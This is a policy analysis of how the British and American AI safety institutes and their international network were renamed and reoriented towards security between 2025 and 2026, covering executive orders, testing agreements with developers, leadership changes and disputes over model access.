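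Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* overstated the change by reporting that the institute would also drop its focus on "the risks of AI". In a statement to Parliament on 24 February (Parallel Parliament, 2025; UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), Kyle warned that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and argued that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if it could reduce the risks.

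Computing also noted that Britain had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week, and took this as a sign that Britain was following the United States towards lighter regulation. This is a plausible account of the political mood, but it can't explain the new name, because Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States did the same.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, raised a different concern in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), which described the defence partnership as a turn towards the use of frontier AI by the military and security services. The government said the partnership's purpose was to assess risks, so this criticism was mainly about where the partnership might lead.

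The AI Security Institute has since moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its stated mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to include nearly everything it did under its old name.

### The American Center's new charge

The American institute was easier to change because it depended on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name and tasks on 3 June. He complained in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new Center would evaluate and improve American AI while keeping it secure.

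It remained part of NIST, and Lutnick gave it these tasks:

- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry with voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- compare American models with those of adversaries, and follow the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition
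- look for weaknesses, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- work on tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies"

The last task is unusual for a testing body because it gives technical staff part of a trade negotiator's job. When officials from Canada or the European Union discuss methods with the Center, they are dealing with an agency that also has instructions to resist some of the rules their governments might want.

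Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute as continuing its "core mission under a new name" and attributed this to support from both parties, industry groups and the public. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie is more accurate about the tests, and Carvao about whose interests the Center was supposed to serve.

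The agreements with developers support both views, because the government made testing agreements with more companies than before but justified them differently. The institute signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. NIST said they were meant to advance "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In May 2026 the Center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan.

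The G7 and the United Nations used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", and Biden also used it in the title of his October 2023 executive order, which he signed on the day the G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima texts. When the Trump administration stopped using the phrase, it was abandoning Biden's language at least as much as the G7's.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. It was a weaker version of a draft he had refused to sign on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

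The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of the order. It sets out a voluntary process for developers:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
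3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 31 March. It could let the government examine the model from 1 March, and might release it to the general public much later. The company could also refuse to take part, since the order explicitly creates no licence or permit.

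The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead this work. The head of NIST is one of several officials they must consult, and the order does not mention the Center. Tanner and colleagues describe NIST as "relegated to a consultative role". They also point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models, and that it is unclear how the order relates to the Center's own testing agreements.

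The new process is also narrower than the Center's mandate, because only cyber abilities count. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a dangerous virus would not qualify, though the Center could still test it under its own agreements. The order has therefore not made the Center redundant.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. It warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if large developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

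The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres assess the models independently and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would take more time and money, but the centres already have secure buildings and contracts with the defence department.

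### The Center in 2026

Apart from the order, the Center also lost two directors that year. In April the White House removed the Center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over temporarily.

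The Center also became less open. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed without explanation the web page about the three new testing agreements. In June officials told the Center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, asked the White House to let the Center publish its research.

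The Center continued some of its work during the pause. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and joint work with Britain's institute. The Center had also evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Reports on Chinese models fit Lutnick's instructions well and are unlikely to annoy American developers.

In an order of 29 September, the White House told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and technology companies signed a separate accord, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The legal definition stayed the same. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that both terms were still in use on the State and Energy departments' websites in December. There is no public sign that the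 order changed the Center's name or duties.

A new task force may affect the Center more. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). On 9 October the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

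None of these steps abolished the Center, but intelligence and security officials had gained authority over frontier AI in June and October. It is hard to tell how much of the testing remains with the Center. The White House had still not released its framework for voluntary testing by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The Network drops "safety"

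The Network's members confirmed its new name in San Diego in early December 2025. The official reason, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is that the name reflects the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep up with AI. Britain became the Network's coordinator. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the Network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress".

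The new name suited the Network's shift from joint testing to written guidance. But measurement had been part of its work from the beginning, so the members did not need a new name to do it.

American preferences may also explain the change. The United States was absent from the 2025 joint tests but hosted the San Diego meeting. According to NIST, the Center takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for American interests. The administration had just removed "safety" from its own institute's name, so it would have found it awkward to host a network of "AI Safety Institutes". The British government did not give this as a reason, so it is an inference, though a likely one.

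If the inference is right, the other members agreed to drop the word "safety" to keep the United States, which has most of the leading developers, as a member. That was a good trade-off for anyone who cared mainly about testing methods.

### Britain depends on the companies' consent

Keeping the United States in the Network did not guarantee British testers access to American models. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked American developers to hold back new models from the British institute, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and added, "Because they're American companies".

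Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. Britain could do little about it, because the institute has no legal power to demand one.

The G7's Code calls for developers to share information with governments but does not specify which ones. Anthropic could therefore have followed the Code by sharing its findings with the US government while the UK government waited.

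The White House reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The article does not attribute the reversal to an international principle. Britain regained access because the American government changed its position, and could lose access if the government changes it again.

One remedy is a law requiring developers to submit their models, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants common international principles first. Waiting for a multilateral agreement could delay the institute's legal powers, though a successful agreement would make them easier to justify.

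Legal powers would work best against a company that was simply reluctant. They would be less useful in a case like September's, when a British order would have conflicted with a White House request. An American developer might have responded by launching its model late in Britain, or not at all, and British testers would still have had nothing to examine.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest it help British companies become trusted testers and define what those companies must be able to do before they test AI for critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the companies. They also want the institute to lead research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They warn against overstretching its technical staff and accept that ministers would have to widen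 its remit. These ideas would give the institute useful work during another interruption, but they wouldn't help Britain find out what an unreleased American model can do.

### The partnership with Canada

Two days after the news that access would resume, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

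- **Standards:** develop compatible standards for AI security and choose priorities for common international ones
- **Information:** share more about security problems, using the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, for sensitive reports
- **Technical work:** regularly exchange findings on frontier models and methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests

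The agreement builds on a May 2024 partnership between Britain and Canada on the "science of AI safety". The cooperation continued even though Britain has changed prime minister twice since the earlier agreement was announced under Rishi Sunak, and Canada has also changed its prime minister. Canada's body is still called the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so the different names did not prevent the two countries from working together.

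The governments linked the partnership to Britain's coming G20 presidency, to their security alliance, and to a call Prime Minister Mark Carney signed in September for control of frontier models. They did not mention the Hiroshima process or the OECD's principles, although both countries endorse them. They made some cautious commitments, promising only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Neither government can give the other access to a model that an American company withholds from both.

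### Domestic politics or a lasting commitment?

Domestic politics explains when and how the national bodies changed. Both renamings followed a change of government, and Lutnick's complaint about censorship came from an American political argument that has no basis in the multilateral texts. Domestic politics also explains why the Center lost a director in four days and why Canada and Japan, which had endorsed the same principles, kept "safety" in their institutes' names.

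The timing supports this reading too. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" more than a year before the G7 and G20 ministers changed their wording, so the national institutions could not have taken their new language from those ministers' texts. Governments more likely changed their own language first and then brought it to the negotiations.

A commitment to public testing that new leaders were unwilling to abandon explains what happened better than politics alone, which would have led to more closures. Trump revoked the order behind the American institute, renamed it and distrusted international governance, but he kept a body to test models, and it then signed agreements with three more companies. Britain's institute outlasted the government that founded it, all ten members stayed in the Network, and Australia announced an institute in November 2025, after both renamings.

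It is harder to say what sustained that commitment. Governments had strong reasons to keep testing, because models were getting better at attacking computer networks and officials wanted to learn what the models could do before their adversaries found out. Developers also supported the American institute. Neither the governments' reasons nor the developers' support depended on a G7 or UN text.

The Code, the OECD's principles and the UN resolution all cover discrimination as well as security. If they had kept the institutions to their original purpose, work on bias should have had some protection. But Britain explicitly stopped focusing on bias, and Lutnick left it off the Center's list, while both countries continued testing for cyberattacks and weapons. The principles backed both kinds of work equally, so national security better explains why governments kept one and dropped the other.
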